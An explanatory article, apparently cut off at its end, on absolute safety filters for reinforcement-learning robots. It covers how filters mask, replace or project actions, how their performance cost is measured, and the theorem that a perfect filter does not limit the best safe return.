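# The performance cost of absolute safety filters on learning agents

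## What is an absolute safety filter, and how does it act on a learning agent?

An absolute safety filter is a component between a learning agent and the machine or environment that the agent controls. It checks every action the agent proposes and overrides any that could lead to a forbidden state, such as a collision. It allows no failures, whereas many other methods in safe machine learning only keep the average number of failures below a set limit. Engineers have built such filters for walking robots, drones and racing cars. Aircraft engineers call much the same arrangement runtime assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller can take over from a complex one.

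A safety filter is attractive because it handles safety separately from the learned controller. The controller may be far too complicated to verify, but the filter can be simple enough for its designers to prove something about it. The usual worry is that a filter forbidding harmless actions along with dangerous ones may slow the agent down at its job or keep it from trying actions it needs to learn from. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, describe this as a common view among researchers, but they dispute it. Understanding the dispute requires some terms from reinforcement learning and control theory.

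### Reinforcement learning

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, define the subject as the problem of an agent that learns behaviour through trial-and-error interaction with a dynamic environment. At each time step, the agent observes the *state* (for a robot, perhaps its position, speed and distance to nearby objects) and chooses an *action*, such as a motor command. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*, which is high when the agent is doing its job well.

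The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. Many policies give each action a probability instead of picking one outright. The total reward the agent collects over an episode is its *return*, and learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected return. Theorists usually discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. The underlying mathematical model, the Markov decision process, consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, and the rewards.

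An agent that always repeats the best behaviour it has found so far will never discover anything better. It therefore has to spend some of its time on *exploration*, trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. An action that would be harmless in simulation can break a physical robot, and an ordinary agent repeats the same mistake many times before its policy changes, so safety matters during training as well as afterwards.

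Learning algorithms also differ in which policy they evaluate. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, an *on-policy* algorithm, such as SARSA, estimates the value of the policy the agent is currently following and gradually improves it. An *off-policy* algorithm, such as Q-learning, follows one policy while estimating the value of another, typically the best one. A safety filter sometimes executes an action the agent did not choose, and only off-policy algorithms are designed to learn from such data.

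### Why avoiding forbidden states is not enough

A filter that blocks only actions whose immediate result is a forbidden state would act too late to prevent some failures. Suppose a car is one metre from a wall and travelling straight at it at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), with no room to steer. Being one metre from the wall is not forbidden, but with brakes that can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, the car needs 6.25 metres to stop. A filter that first intervenes at this point cannot prevent the crash. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the root difficulty in safety-critical control is that actions that break no rule when they are taken can lead to states from which failure is unavoidable.

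So the filter has to keep the agent within a smaller region than the set of states that are not yet failures. For the car, this region can be calculated exactly. With distance d to the wall, speed v and braking strength b, the car can stop in time if d is greater than v²/(2b). At one metre from the wall, it can stop from any speed below 4 metres per second.

A *safe set* is a set of states that contains no failures and within which some policy can keep the system forever. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) points out that a safe set is usually easy to find. For a robot in a room where nothing else moves, all the positions in which it stands still without touching anything form one, since it can stay safe by never moving. But a robot that never moves is of little use. Early self-driving prototypes had a milder form of this problem and would settle for the off-ramp after failing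 to merge into moderately busy traffic.

Ideally, a filter would guard the *largest safe set*, which contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever. A filter that guards a smaller set is still safe, but it forbids some harmless behaviour. Researchers call a filter *permissive* if it allows most safe actions, and *perfect* if it overrides only actions that would take the agent outside the largest safe set. Nobody can compute a perfect filter for most robots of practical interest.

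The shape of the largest safe set depends on the whole state, not only on position. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) computed this set for a model vehicle on a race track, with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second and acceleration and braking limited to 1 metre per second squared. As speed rises, the region of safe positions shrinks away from the edges of the track, because a faster vehicle needs more room to stop or turn.

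A safe set is defined so that *some* policy can keep the system inside it, but a working filter needs a specific policy that does this. That policy is the *fallback controller*, such as full braking for a car or hovering for a drone. The safety guarantee follows by induction. If the fallback can keep the system safe from the present state, and the filter only passes actions after which the fallback could still do so, then the same holds at the next step and every step after.

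### Zero tolerance against a budget of violations

Most research on safe reinforcement learning uses a weaker rule. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the environment returns a cost alongside the reward, such as 1 for each step spent in a forbidden area and 0 otherwise. The designer sets a limit on this cost. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays within the limit.

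The difference is that the constraint limits only the expected cost. If a crash costs 1 and the limit is 0.01 per episode, a policy that crashes once in every hundred episodes satisfies the constraint. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy can meet its budget on average and still take isolated unsafe actions. The limits in use are often generous, too. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) count a policy as safe in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots, when its cost per episode stays below 25. In tasks where each step above a speed limit costs 1, a policy can speed on 24 steps in every episode and still pass.

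An absolute rule instead requires that the probability of ever entering a forbidden state be exactly zero. Oh and colleagues note that this can be seen as the extreme case of the constrained process, with a budget of zero. This is mathematically true because costs are never negative, so an average cost of zero rules out any violation. In practice, designers usually set the limit above zero, according to *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). An absolute filter also has to work from the first step, whereas most methods built on the constrained process learn what is dangerous by incurring costs, so they violate the rule during training, especially early on.

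The chance constraint lies between the two, requiring safety with probability at least 1 − δ for some small δ. Hsu and colleagues think this is appropriate for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less so for a car, because many of the most important events on the road are so rare that a statistical assessment can miss them.

Even an absolute filter guarantees safety only against a specified class of failures and under specified operating conditions, such as winds up to a certain strength or brakes of at least a certain quality. Hsu and colleagues call it a fundamental misinterpretation to read the guarantee as a promise that nothing can ever go wrong. If the real system behaves in a way that the filter's model does not cover, the proof no longer applies. Designers often narrow the guarantee further. A self-driving car cannot prevent another driver from ramming it, so the specification may cover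 only collisions for which the car would be at fault.

### Masking, replacement and projection

A filter that can tell safe actions from unsafe ones still needs a way to keep the agent from taking the unsafe ones. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) sort the methods that give hard guarantees into three groups.

In *masking*, the filter determines which actions are safe in the current state and removes the rest before the agent chooses. If the policy assigns probabilities to actions, the filter sets the unsafe ones to zero and scales up the others in proportion so they sum to one. The filter must check every action at every step, which is easy with four actions but hard with a continuous range of steering angles. If it can verify only one or two actions in the time available, the agent has hardly any choice left and cannot learn properly.

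In *replacement*, the filter checks only the action the agent has chosen, passes it on if it is safe and substitutes another if it is not. The substitute may be drawn at random from the safe actions or come from the fallback controller, which is the only feasible option when there is no time to work out the full set of safe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), the original paper on shielding, suggests a gentler variant in which the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the filter executes the first safe one.

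*Projection* also acts after the agent proposes an action, but it picks the safe action closest to the proposed one. If the agent proposes to steer 20 degrees left and anything beyond 12 is dangerous, the filter steers 12. At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem, minimising the distance from the proposed action subject to safety. This makes sense only where there is a meaningful way to measure the distance between actions.

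A made-up example shows how much these methods can differ. Suppose a policy would accelerate with probability 0.6, coast with probability 0.3 and brake with probability 0.1, but accelerating is unsafe in the current state. The vehicle's actual action probabilities under each method are then as follows.

| Method | Accelerate | Coast | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Masking | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
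| Replacement by a random safe action | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Replacement by a braking fallback | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Projection to the nearest safe action | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

All four filters are equally safe, but the agent gathers quite different experience under each. Projection moves the probability of forbidden actions to the boundary of the allowed set, while a fixed fallback moves it to a single action.

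A sound filter never passes a dangerous action, but it may reject a harmless one because it generally cannot verify every action that is safe.

### How a filter tells safe actions from unsafe ones

The most thorough method is *reachability analysis*. Before the system ever runs, a computer works out a value V for every state: the closest the system will ever come to failure if the controller does its best from now on and every disturbance, such as wind, does its worst. If g(x) measures how far state x is from failure, with negative numbers for failure itself, then V satisfies

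V(x) = min { g(x), max over actions of min over disturbances of V(next state) }.

The states where V is zero or more make up the largest safe set. The filter predicts the next state, looks up V for that state, and allows the action if V is not negative. The table of V values grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. Researchers have trained neural networks to approximate V for larger systems, but these approximations do not guarantee safety without further checks.

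A *control barrier function* is a function h of the state that is positive inside some safe set and zero on its edge. This set is often smaller than the largest safe set, but it is easier to use. For the car facing the wall, h could be the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. The filter allows h to shrink, but requires its rate of change to be at least −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The car may therefore use up its spare distance quickly while it has plenty, but only more and more slowly as it runs out, at a rate that depends on the designer's choice of α. These filters usually intervene by projection, and for many machines the optimisation is simple enough to solve in real time. Finding a valid h is harder, because there is no general recipe.

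*Forward simulation* needs no map of the state space. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions. In the simplest, called model predictive shielding, the filter simulates one step of the proposed action followed by the fallback manoeuvre. It accepts the action only if the whole simulated run avoids failure and ends in a small region already known to be safe, such as standing still. Related predictive filters search for a safe plan at each step instead of relying on a fixed manoeuvre. Either kind of filter rejects an action if its fallback could not have rescued the system, even if the agent's own next moves would have been safe.

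*Logical shields* come from computer science and work on discrete states. The designer writes the rule in a formal language and supplies a simplified model of the environment, and an algorithm treats them as a game that the environment wins if the rule is broken. The shield forbids any action that would let the environment win. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. Its inlet valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and, to limit wear, must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. If no water flows out in that time, opening the valve can add 6 litres before it can be closed, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. The algorithm derives this limit by looking ahead, so the designer doesn't have to specify it.

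A newer version computes the probability that each action in each state will eventually lead to a violation, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards, and blocks actions whose probability exceeds a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lets the user set this threshold. The shield is absolute when the threshold is zero. The paper's sample code sets it to 0.05, which allows some risk by design.

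### One action through a filter

For example, a small wheeled robot is driving down a corridor towards a wall at 1 metre per second. The wall is 0.58 metres away, and the robot's motors can accelerate or brake it at up to 1 metre per second squared. The filter uses forward simulation, runs ten times a second and has full braking as its fallback. The robot can still stop in 0.5 metres, so it is in the safe set with 8 centimetres to spare.

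The task policy, which earns reward for speed, proposes full acceleration. The filter simulates a tenth of a second of this, which would leave the robot moving at 1.1 metres per second, 0.475 metres from the wall. The filter then simulates the fallback, which is to brake. Stopping from that speed takes 0.605 metres, so the simulated robot hits the wall, and the filter rejects the action.

What happens next depends on how the filter intervenes. A filter that replaces actions brakes at full strength. One that projects makes the smallest sufficient correction, which for the moment is to slow by about 0.2 metres per second squared. With masking, the policy could not have proposed acceleration at all. If its options were accelerate, coast and brake, the mask would have removed coasting too, since a tenth of a second at constant speed leaves 0.48 metres for a stop that takes 0.5.

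If the filter brakes, then a tenth of a second later the robot is moving at 0.9 metres per second and still has 8 centimetres to spare, because the spare distance was calculated on the assumption that the robot would brake. If the policy keeps proposing full acceleration, the filter brakes for seven steps in a row, until the robot has slowed to 0.3 metres per second and one proposal passes. The next one fails. Wang and colleagues warn that filters that switch between two controllers can cause this stop-and-go motion, known as chatter. These calculations assume that the brakes always work at full strength. If the floor might be wet, the simulation would have to use the weakest braking the floor allows.

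When the filter brakes after the policy proposed to accelerate, the environment returns a new state and a reward that result from braking. The training designer has to choose whether to credit the reward to the proposed action or the executed one.

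## What should count as the cost of a filter, and how is it measured?

A claim that a filter reduced an agent's performance by 10% means little without a baseline. The baseline might be the best possible behaviour with no safety rule, or the behaviour of another trained agent that falls short of that best. These baselines can give very different figures for the same filter.

### Four returns and the gaps between them

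Suppose a delivery robot earns 100 minus the number of steps it takes. The shortest route takes 10 steps but crosses a forbidden area, and the shortest route that avoids the area takes 12. The robot's filter also blocks a strip of harmless ground around the area, so the best route it allows takes 16 steps. After N training steps with the filter on, the robot has found a route that takes 18 steps.

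| Policy | Steps | Return | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best unrestricted policy | 10 | 90 | |
| Best policy that never fails | 12 | 88 | 2 (cost of the rule) |
| Best policy obtainable through the filter | 16 | 84 | 4 (cost of the margin) |
| What the agent reaches after N training steps | 18 | 82 | 2 (cost in learning) |

The total cost is 8. A perfect filter would reduce it by 4, and longer or better training could reduce it by another 2. The remaining 2 comes from the safety rule itself, so no improvement to the filter or the training can remove it.

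If the filter is sound, none of these costs can be negative. The policies available through the filter are a subset of the policies that never fail, which are a subset of all policies. The best policy in a subset cannot outperform the best policy in the full set.

Percentage losses can be misleading because the zero point of a reward is usually arbitrary. A loss of 8 from 90 is about 9%. If each delivery earned 20 minus the number of steps, the robot would take exactly the same routes but lose 8 out of 10, or 80%. Real benchmarks have the same problem. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) added 5 to the reward at every step of a pendulum-balancing task, which raised the highest possible return from 0 to 1,000. Before the change, a loss could not be expressed as a percentage of the maximum, because the maximum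 was 0. Losses in steps, minutes or completed deliveries are easier to interpret.

For most tasks, researchers can observe only the return in the table's last row, because the others require solving the task exactly. They therefore train a second agent without the filter and compare the two. But the unfiltered agent also loses some return through imperfect learning. If it finds a route of 13 steps, it earns 87, and the filter appears to cost 5 instead of 8. If it trains badly and needs 20 steps, the filter appears to add 2. So if the filtered agent earns more, the filter may have helped with learning, but the safety rule could still have a cost.

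The cost of mismatch is a separate measure that compares two policies run through the filter, one trained without it and one trained with it. Suppose the policy trained without the filter keeps heading for the 10-step route and the filter keeps turning it back, so it takes 25 steps and earns 75. The policy trained with the filter earns 82, so the cost of mismatch is 7. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents and, to find such effects, tested their policies with the filter on and off.

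### The price of tightening a violation budget

When a rule allows an average cost of up to d per episode, the best achievable return depends on d. The slope of this curve is the *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, which is the return lost for each unit that d is lowered. In the delivery example, suppose each trip through the forbidden area has a cost of 1. If d is 0.3, the robot can take the shortcut on 30% of its deliveries and average a return of 88.6. The best return is therefore 88 + 2d until d reaches 1, and the multiplier is 2. Above 1, the limit no longer restricts the robot and the multiplier is zero.

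Designers can also use the multiplier to train the agent. They subtract λ × (cost − d) from the return and let the agent maximise the result, instead of imposing the limit directly. The robot always takes the shortcut if λ is below 2 and never takes it if λ is above 2. At exactly 2, both routes are equally good, so the robot might take the shortcut every time and exceed its budget of 0.3. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) points out that this ambiguity affects budgets above zero. For a budget of exactly zero, any sufficiently large penalty works.

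Tightening a safety limit tends to reduce an agent's return by more at each step. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the best return is a concave function of the limit, so each further unit of tightening loses at least as much return as the one before. This holds because an agent can mix policies. If it follows the best policy for a limit of 10 in half its episodes and the best policy for a limit of 20 in the rest, it meets a limit of 15 on average, and its return is the average of the two. The best policy for a limit of 15 must achieve at least that return, so going from 15 to 10 loses at least as much as going from 20 to 15.

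In this example, the multiplier stays at 2 as d approaches zero, even though a standard upper bound on it can go to infinity. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) sets out this bound, which uses a reference policy whose cost is strictly below the limit d. The multiplier is at most the best return minus the reference policy's return, divided by the gap between d and the reference policy's cost. Costs are never negative, so that gap can't exceed d. If the reference policy leaves the robot parked and earns nothing, the bound is 882 at d = 0.1 and 8,802 at d = 0.01. This increase isn't evidence that the multiplier itself grows.

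In other problems, the multiplier can grow without bound as the budget d approaches zero. If the best return were 88 + 2√d, the multiplier would be 1/√d, which is 10 at d = 0.01 and 100 at d = 0.0001. Yet tightening the budget from 1 to 0 would lower the return by only 2 points. The multiplier near zero is the rate at which return falls as the last bit of risk is removed, so it can be very large even when the whole rule lowers the return only slightly.

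Massiani and colleagues proved that a finite penalty is enough to enforce a zero budget, provided there is a limit on how long the system can take to fail once failure is unavoidable. The penalty may have to be large, because discounting shrinks it. With γ = 0.6, a crash five steps after the point of no return counts, when the system is at that point, for 8% of its full penalty. In their simulated satellite, which earned 1 for each step near its target position, the penalty had to be 111.

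The performance lost to a safety limit is hard to measure by experiment because the results also depend on how well the agents were trained. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with 25 different fixed multipliers on each of eight simulated tasks and plotted return against safety cost. In one navigation task, the curve was steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it, while in another the slope was roughly constant. For a hopping robot with a speed limit, the curve was steep, then flatter, then steep again above a cost of about 300. This curve is not concave, so some of the agents must have fallen short of the best policy for their cost. Tightening the hopping robot's cost limit from 400 to 25 lowered its average return from 1,980 to 1,292 with fixed multipliers. With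 a multiplier that adjusted itself during training, the return was about 1,683 at both limits.

Reward lost because of a safety rule is hardest to distinguish from reward lost because of poor learning when the rule allows no violations. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) describes experiments on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, with the limit on safety violations lowered from the usual 25 to 0. Methods based on Lagrange multipliers could no longer earn a reasonable reward, which the paper attributes to unstable training. The paper's own method earned far more with very few violations, so most of the reward the other methods lost was probably due to difficulty in learning rather than the rule itself.

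Such methods might struggle because of how they commonly adjust the multiplier, raising it when the measured cost is above d and lowering it when the cost is below d. With d = 0, the cost can never be below d, so every violation raises the multiplier and nothing lowers it. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) notes that many learning algorithms are especially sensitive to large multipliers and to swings in them. Bounds on how much training data is needed also tend to get worse as the spare room shrinks, as in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025).

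### Measures other than return

The *intervention rate* is the share of time steps on which the filter changes the proposed action. It is easy to record, but it measures only how often the policy and the filter disagree, not how much the disagreement reduces performance. The disengagement rates of self-driving cars, which count how often the automated system hands over to a human, have a similar weakness. In a simulated spacecraft-docking task, Hamilton and colleagues trained two groups of agents with the same filter and penalized one group for each intervention. In tests with the filter on, the penalized group docked in 88% of runs and the other group in 85%, even though the filter intervened about once in 710 steps for the penalized group and on 242 of 349 steps for the other.

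A return that includes safety penalties does not measure task performance. The two groups' returns were 2.1 and −22.5, but the return in these tests included a deduction of at least 0.1 for every step above a speed limit. If each of the 242 interventions came with such a deduction, the deductions account for almost the whole gap. The group with the lower return finished in about half the time.

The *size of corrections* is the average distance between the proposed action and the executed one. Unlike the intervention rate, it distinguishes a slight turn of the wheel from an emergency stop. But a slight turn at a junction can send a vehicle down a much longer road, while a hard stop may delay it by only a second.

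*Permissiveness* has more than one definition. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines it by the set of policies that the filter leaves completely unchanged. By this definition, a zero-tolerance shield calculated from an exact model is as permissive as a safe filter can be, because it never interferes with a safe policy. The paper also reports the share of an agent's actions that the shield allows in experiments, which depends heavily on the agent. In one drone-delivery task, the same zero-tolerance shield allowed 98.7% of the actions of an agent trained to be timid, 76% of a random agent's actions, and only 16% of the actions of an agent trained to ignore safety. Neither measure accounts for whether the blocked actions would have earned any reward.

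Researchers often measure learning speed by the number of training steps an agent takes to reach a set return. The result depends on the return they choose. The filtered delivery robot might reach 80 sooner than an unfiltered one, but it will never reach 86, because the best route its filter allows earns 84. The measure also leaves out everything that happens after the agent reaches the chosen return.

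*Computing time per step* matters because a filter has to finish its check before the next action is due. Heck and colleagues' zero-tolerance shield handled about 2,200 checks a second on their largest model, including simulation time, which is ample for a robot that acts ten times a second. But an average can hide the occasional slow check that causes trouble in a real-time system, and it excludes the work of building the filter.

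A filter can also make control jerky, as in the corridor robot's stop-and-go chatter. One way to measure this is the average change in the executed action from one step to the next. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* warns that control which jumps between extremes can wear out machinery, waste energy and cause unwanted vibrations. None of this lowers the return unless the reward function penalizes it. Unfiltered agents often learn jerky control too, so the relevant measure is the difference in jerkiness between the filtered and unfiltered agents.

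### What a fair comparison needs

Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate published studies of safe reinforcement learning from the original code. They found that the experimenters had often given the safe methods an easier problem than the ordinary methods. When Hamilton and colleagues corrected for this, almost all the improvements credited to the safe methods disappeared. Errors of this kind make a filter seem to reduce performance less than it does.

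Some studies narrowed the range of starting states for the safe agent only, so the ordinary agent had to learn to handle more situations. Both agents should start from the same states, all inside the filter's safe set.

Unequal tuning can also make comparisons between agents with and without a filter unfair. Learning algorithms have settings, such as the size of each update, that strongly affect the result. Some researchers tuned these for their own method and left the ordinary agent with the defaults. Giving each agent the same number of tuning trials would be fairer than giving them identical settings, because the best settings with a filter may differ from the best without one.

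Hamilton and colleagues also argue that a simulation should end when the agent crashes, if a real machine could not carry on. Otherwise, in the pendulum example, the unfiltered agent would have to learn to swing a fallen pendulum back up as well as to balance it. But if most rewards are negative, ending the run at a crash may lead the agent to learn to crash as soon as possible, so they added 5 to each reward.

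Finally, a filter's cost should be measured over several training runs, because changing the *random seed*, the number that determines a run's random choices, can turn a successful agent into a failure. Hamilton and colleagues recommend at least 5 seeds and used 10, but even 10 may be too few. In Spoor and colleagues' experiments with a four-legged robot, one training method had an average return of 3,387 at a cost limit of 25 but only 2,727 at the looser limit of 400, even though loosening the limit cannot lower the best possible return. At the looser limit, the standard deviation across seeds was 1,055, which gives the average of 10 runs a standard error of about 330.

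### Punished agents and unrestricted agents

Many experiments compare a filtered agent with an unfiltered one that loses points for each violation. If the delivery robot loses 5 points for entering the forbidden area, the shortcut earns 85 and the safe route earns 88, so its best policy is to obey the rule. Comparing the filtered agent with this penalized agent can reveal the cost of the margin and of differences in learning, which add up to at most 6 points here, but not the cost of the rule. Massiani and colleagues show more generally that, under their conditions, a large enough penalty makes the best unfiltered policy the same as the best policy that never fails.

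Their theorem applies to policies that maximise the penalised return exactly. A trained neural network may still break the rule occasionally, so a punished agent often lies between an unrestricted agent and a safe one, and it is hard to know where.

Ending the run at a crash has a similar effect without any explicit penalty, because the agent loses any reward it would have earned afterwards. In the pendulum task, each run lasts up to 200 steps and each step is worth up to 5 points, so an agent that fails at step 50 loses up to 750 points. Hamilton and colleagues' unfiltered agents, trained with an on-policy algorithm and no penalty, lasted all 200 steps in every test. They averaged 987 points, and agents trained and tested with the filter averaged 988. But keeping the pendulum up both satisfies the safety rule and earns the reward, so these near-identical returns are weak evidence about tasks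 in which the two conflict.

The right baseline depends on the question. Measuring the cost of a speed limit requires an unfiltered agent that can speed without ending the run and receives only the task reward. An engineer choosing between a filter and a penalty should use an agent trained with the penalty as the baseline, tuned as carefully as the filtered one. If breaking the rule would destroy the machine, ending the run at the first violation is realistic, and the cost of the rule may be close to zero.

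## Does a perfect filter limit what an agent can eventually achieve?

Oh and colleagues prove that an agent that trains and works behind a perfect safety filter can eventually earn as much reward as the best policy that never fails. For perfect filters, this contradicts the belief that a hard safety filter lowers the performance an agent can reach, however long it trains. They cite four papers from 2019 to 2023 for that belief.

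### The theorem

The theorem concerns a *safety-critical Markov decision process*, an ordinary Markov decision process with a set F of failure states added. The agent must maximise its expected return while keeping its probability of ever entering F at exactly zero.

Let Ω be the largest safe set. An action is safe in a state of Ω if every state that could follow it, however improbable, is also in Ω. Oh and colleagues prove that a fixed policy is certain to avoid failure from every starting point in Ω if and only if it chooses only safe actions. Safe actions keep the agent inside Ω, so it cannot fail. An unsafe action has some chance of taking the agent outside Ω, where no policy is guaranteed to avoid failure. If some policy were, adding the states it could reach to Ω would make a larger safe set, which is impossible because Ω is the largest.

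A perfect filter is a function φ that takes the state s and the proposed action a and returns the action to execute. It has two properties:

- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever the agent proposes.
- φ(s, a) = a if a is already safe.

The definition allows the filter to replace an unsafe action with any safe one, as long as it always makes the same replacement for the same proposed action in the same state. For example, the filter could brake fully or choose the safe action nearest to the one proposed.

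The *filtered Markov decision process* treats the filter as part of the environment. The agent proposes action a in state s, the environment executes φ(s, a), and the agent receives the reward for the executed action. The agent needs no information about the filter. To the agent, pressing the accelerator near a wall is an action that slows the car down.

The theorem has three parts. If every episode starts in Ω, the agent never fails during training, no matter how bad its policy is. Any learning algorithm that provably converges on ordinary discounted processes with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered process, because it is one of these processes. And if a policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered process, then running it through the same filter gives a return within ε of that of the best policy that never fails.

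The proof of the last part compares two equations for V(s), the highest expected return from state s. For an agent that may choose only safe actions,

V(s) = max over safe actions a of { r(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state) }.

For an agent behind the filter,

V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ × expected V(next state after φ(s, a)) }.

The filter φ never outputs an unsafe action, and it leaves safe actions unchanged, so its possible outputs in state s are exactly the safe actions. Both equations therefore take the maximum of the same quantity over the same set. Because γ is below 1, an equation of this form has only one bounded solution, so the two values are equal in every state.

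For example, suppose that in some state braking leads to a return of 7, coasting to 10, and accelerating to 12, but accelerating is unsafe. If the agent proposes to accelerate, it gets 7 when the filter falls back to braking and 10 when the filter substitutes the nearest safe action, which is coasting. With either filter, the best available return is 10, because the agent can propose coasting itself. An agent that obeys the rule without a filter has the same best return. If the filter also wrongly rejected coasting, the best return would fall to 7.

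The convergence part of the theorem relies on existing proofs that the learning algorithm converges. Such proofs exist for Q-learning with a table of values, for instance, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. No general proof exists for the deep neural networks that control most learning robots, so for these the theorem shows that a good policy is available but not that training will find it.

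Parts of this result are older. Alshiekh and colleagues treated the shield as part of the environment in 2017 and concluded that learning algorithms would still converge. They also proved that their shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a rule violation in some environment consistent with the designer's simplified model. But they did not compare the agent's final return with that of the best safe policy. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) made that comparison for systems with finitely many states. It proved that the best policy under its shield is also the best among all policies whose probability of failure stays within a chosen limit, which may be zero. Oh and colleagues describe their proof as the first. It does appear to be new for continuous states and actions, which most robots have, and for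 agents that have no information about the filter.

### The experiment

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, on a simulated robot called Car with two separately driven wheels. In the Goal task, the robot earns reward for approaching and reaching a fixed goal, and it must not touch any of four pillars or cross a square wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along the edge of a circle inside a square wall that it must not cross.

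The experiments used two filters that share a learned fallback policy. The simulation-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepts the action if the robot slows almost to a standstill without a violation. Since a stationary robot is safe in these tasks, this filter is sound as long as its simulation is accurate. The value-based filter uses a neural network to estimate how close to failure the robot would come, which is faster but can be wrong.

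The agents behind both filters learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm. The comparison agents used either SAC without a filter or constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits violations on average. Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

The simulation-based filter allowed no violations in any run. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. On Goal, both filtered agents and the unfiltered SAC agent reached nearly the same final return in about the same time. CPO's return was much lower within the training budget, but it caught up when trained to convergence.

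On Circle, the agent with the simulation-based filter learned much faster than the others and finished with a clearly higher return than both the value-filtered agent and unfiltered SAC. CPO achieved almost no return within the training budget and, after much longer training, reached about the level of unfiltered SAC. Oh and colleagues suggest that an agent trying to go fast on this task often crashes into the wall, so the filter prevents many wasted episodes. On Goal, the direct route is often clear anyway.

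The theorem explains the equal returns on Goal but not the higher return on Circle. A filter cannot add behaviours, so the unfiltered SAC agent could in principle have driven exactly as the higher-scoring filtered agent did. The unfiltered agent's return had levelled off by the end of training, so it had probably settled on a worse way of driving.

The experiment could not have detected a loss of performance from the safety rule itself, because the unfiltered SAC agent's episodes ended at the first violation, which works like a penalty. Following the rule also reduces performance little in these tasks, since the circle lies entirely inside the wall.

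The comparison of learning speeds leaves out the training needed to build the filter. The fallback policy trained for 2 million steps, 20 times the number allotted to Goal and 13 times the number allotted to Circle. This extra training matters less to an engineer who reuses one filter for many tasks than to someone with a single task. The comparison with CPO is weaker still, because CPO ran with its released settings and a smaller network, whereas the experimenters tuned the value-based filter's threshold for high return and few violations.

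### The limits of the theorem

The theorem compares the filtered agent with the best policy that never fails, not with the best unrestricted policy. For the delivery robot described earlier, a perfect filter would raise the best obtainable return from 84 to 88 by removing the safety margin, but the rule would still prevent the robot from earning the 90 points available through the forbidden area. Oh and colleagues call it a misconception that "enforcing safety inevitably limits the agent's attainable performance". They are right that the limit is not inevitable, but enforcing safety does limit performance in tasks where the best behaviour breaks the rule.

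The result is also asymptotic, meaning that it describes where learning ends up, not how long that takes. It would still hold if the filter made training a hundred times slower. The theorem assumes that every episode starts inside the largest safe set, so it doesn't cover a robot that is already sliding towards a staircase when someone switches it on.

The theorem's most restrictive assumption is that a perfect filter is available. Exact methods for computing one can handle at most about six variables, but the robot's observations contain 40 numbers on Circle and 72 on Goal. Neither filter in the experiment was perfect, so the experiment tests whether the theorem's conclusion still holds with approximate filters rather than the theorem as stated.

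If a filter is sound but also rejects some safe actions, the same proof works with the actions the filter accepts in place of all the safe ones. The agent can eventually reach the best return obtainable through that filter, which is 84 for the delivery robot. The gap between this and the best safe return depends on which safe actions the filter rejects, and the theorem sets no limit on it.

A filter that relies on inexact estimates may have to accept some dangerous actions to be sure of keeping the best safe policy available. *ProSh* (2025) analyzes a shield meant to keep an agent's expected discounted cost below a limit d, using an estimate of future cost that may be wrong by up to Δ. To guarantee that the best safe policy remains available, the shield has to start with an allowance of d + 2Δ. The true cost can then be as high as d + 2Δ + Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for costs.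 With d = 0, Δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.102. If a violation has a cost of 1, that would permit roughly one early violation in every ten episodes. Agents may do much better than this bound, but it does not guarantee both the best return and zero violations unless the estimate is exact.

### Worst-case disturbances

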